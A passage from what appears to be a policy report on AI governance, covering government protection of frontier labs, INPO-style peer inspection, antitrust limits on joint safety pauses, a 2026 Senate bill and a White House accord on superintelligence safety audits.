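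Drug regulators can keep a promise to delay generic competition because generic drugs need their approval. No American agency can keep a foreign open-weight model off the internet for six months. A ban on open-weight models would also be hard to make conditional on each lab's safety work, because lifting it for one careless lab would expose every other lab to the same competition. The government could more easily deny a single lab government contracts, permission to cooperate with other labs, or help against distillation.

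The effect also depends on when the government withdraws protection. Suppose, in the worked example, that a protected lab would lose only half its $150 billion of future profit in an accident. If the government then withdrew protection, reducing the remaining $75 billion by a third, the accident would cost the lab $100 billion in total. The lab would spend $6.9 billion on safety, the same as it would without protection. Withdrawing protection after a failed inspection could have a much stronger effect, because a careless lab is far more likely to fail an inspection than to cause a catastrophe.

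### Inspection by other companies

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a reactor is a member. INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer uses the grades when setting premiums.

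Joseph Rees explains the utilities' motive in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each utility had a reason to worry about the worst operator. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from several a year in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Better equipment and stricter federal regulation contributed, so the inspections probably don't explain the whole improvement.

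INPO also relied on a government regulator that could close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made major changes only after the regulator shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which at first had neither outside inspections nor penalties, did worse. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members reduced pollution more slowly than other chemical companies.

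Frontier labs share the utilities' motive, because an AI disaster at one could lead governments to restrict them all. But most utilities had regional monopolies in 1979 and could reveal their mistakes without losing customers to one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be showing their weaknesses to direct competitors, even if open-weight models were banned.

### Letting labs cooperate on safety

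Labs could ease the pressure to race without excluding anyone by agreeing on tests and delays, but American antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause in AI development could look like an agreement to limit output.

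Labs that agree to pause may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and checks on compliance, would also help prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement. Felstead points out that a law requiring every lab to stop at a specified level of danger would largely remove the problem, because the labs would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

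Labs can also cooperate in milder ways. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists testing one another's models, sharing accident reports and pooling computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may discourage tests of unreleased models. According to Meserole, antitrust concerns also kept members of the Frontier Model Forum from even discussing how to counter distillation. Just Security concedes that commercial and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

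In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay developing or releasing models. A company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove it had acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department first, and the department could ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the overall risk.

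The bill also includes some shielding, because the risks it covers include distillation by Chinese companies that seriously threatens national security. Its safeguards also have gaps. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing and dividing up markets among the things that would stay illegal, but the bill applies that explicit limit to sharing information and help, not to joint delays. The notices to the Justice Department would be secret, so customers might not know that a new model was late because its maker had agreed to wait.

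People who support safety cooperation disagree about an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed having Congress write one, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that restricted competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. A Just Security article by people who had worked on an earlier version of the proposal argues, however, that guidance from federal agencies wouldn't stop lawsuits by private companies or state governments.

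An antitrust exemption would address the rivalry between leading labs that a ban on open-weight models leaves in place. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each trust the others to finish a test before releasing a model, none would fall behind by waiting. But they might also use joint delays to keep selling older models at high prices. Open-weight competition would limit that abuse, so a government that allowed the labs to cooperate would have more reason to keep open-weight models on the market.

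### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised to set up internal safety controls and a team to check that the controls work, and to appoint an independent external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

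The companies later agreed on dates. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that they are to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The audits have no deadline.

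Unlike a ban, the accord excludes nobody and creates no extra profit. It could raise safety spending directly, since labs have to pay for the teams and auditors. But it doesn't limit how fast they develop new models, and Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race. In his model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept the same pace. But labs would speed up because development would seem less dangerous, so the probability would fall only to 66 per cent.

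The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns. Unlike the nuclear utilities, each lab hires its own auditor, and no regulator can close a lab that does badly. The audits could at least show how much computing power and staff time each lab devotes to safety, but the accord doesn't require labs to publish the results.
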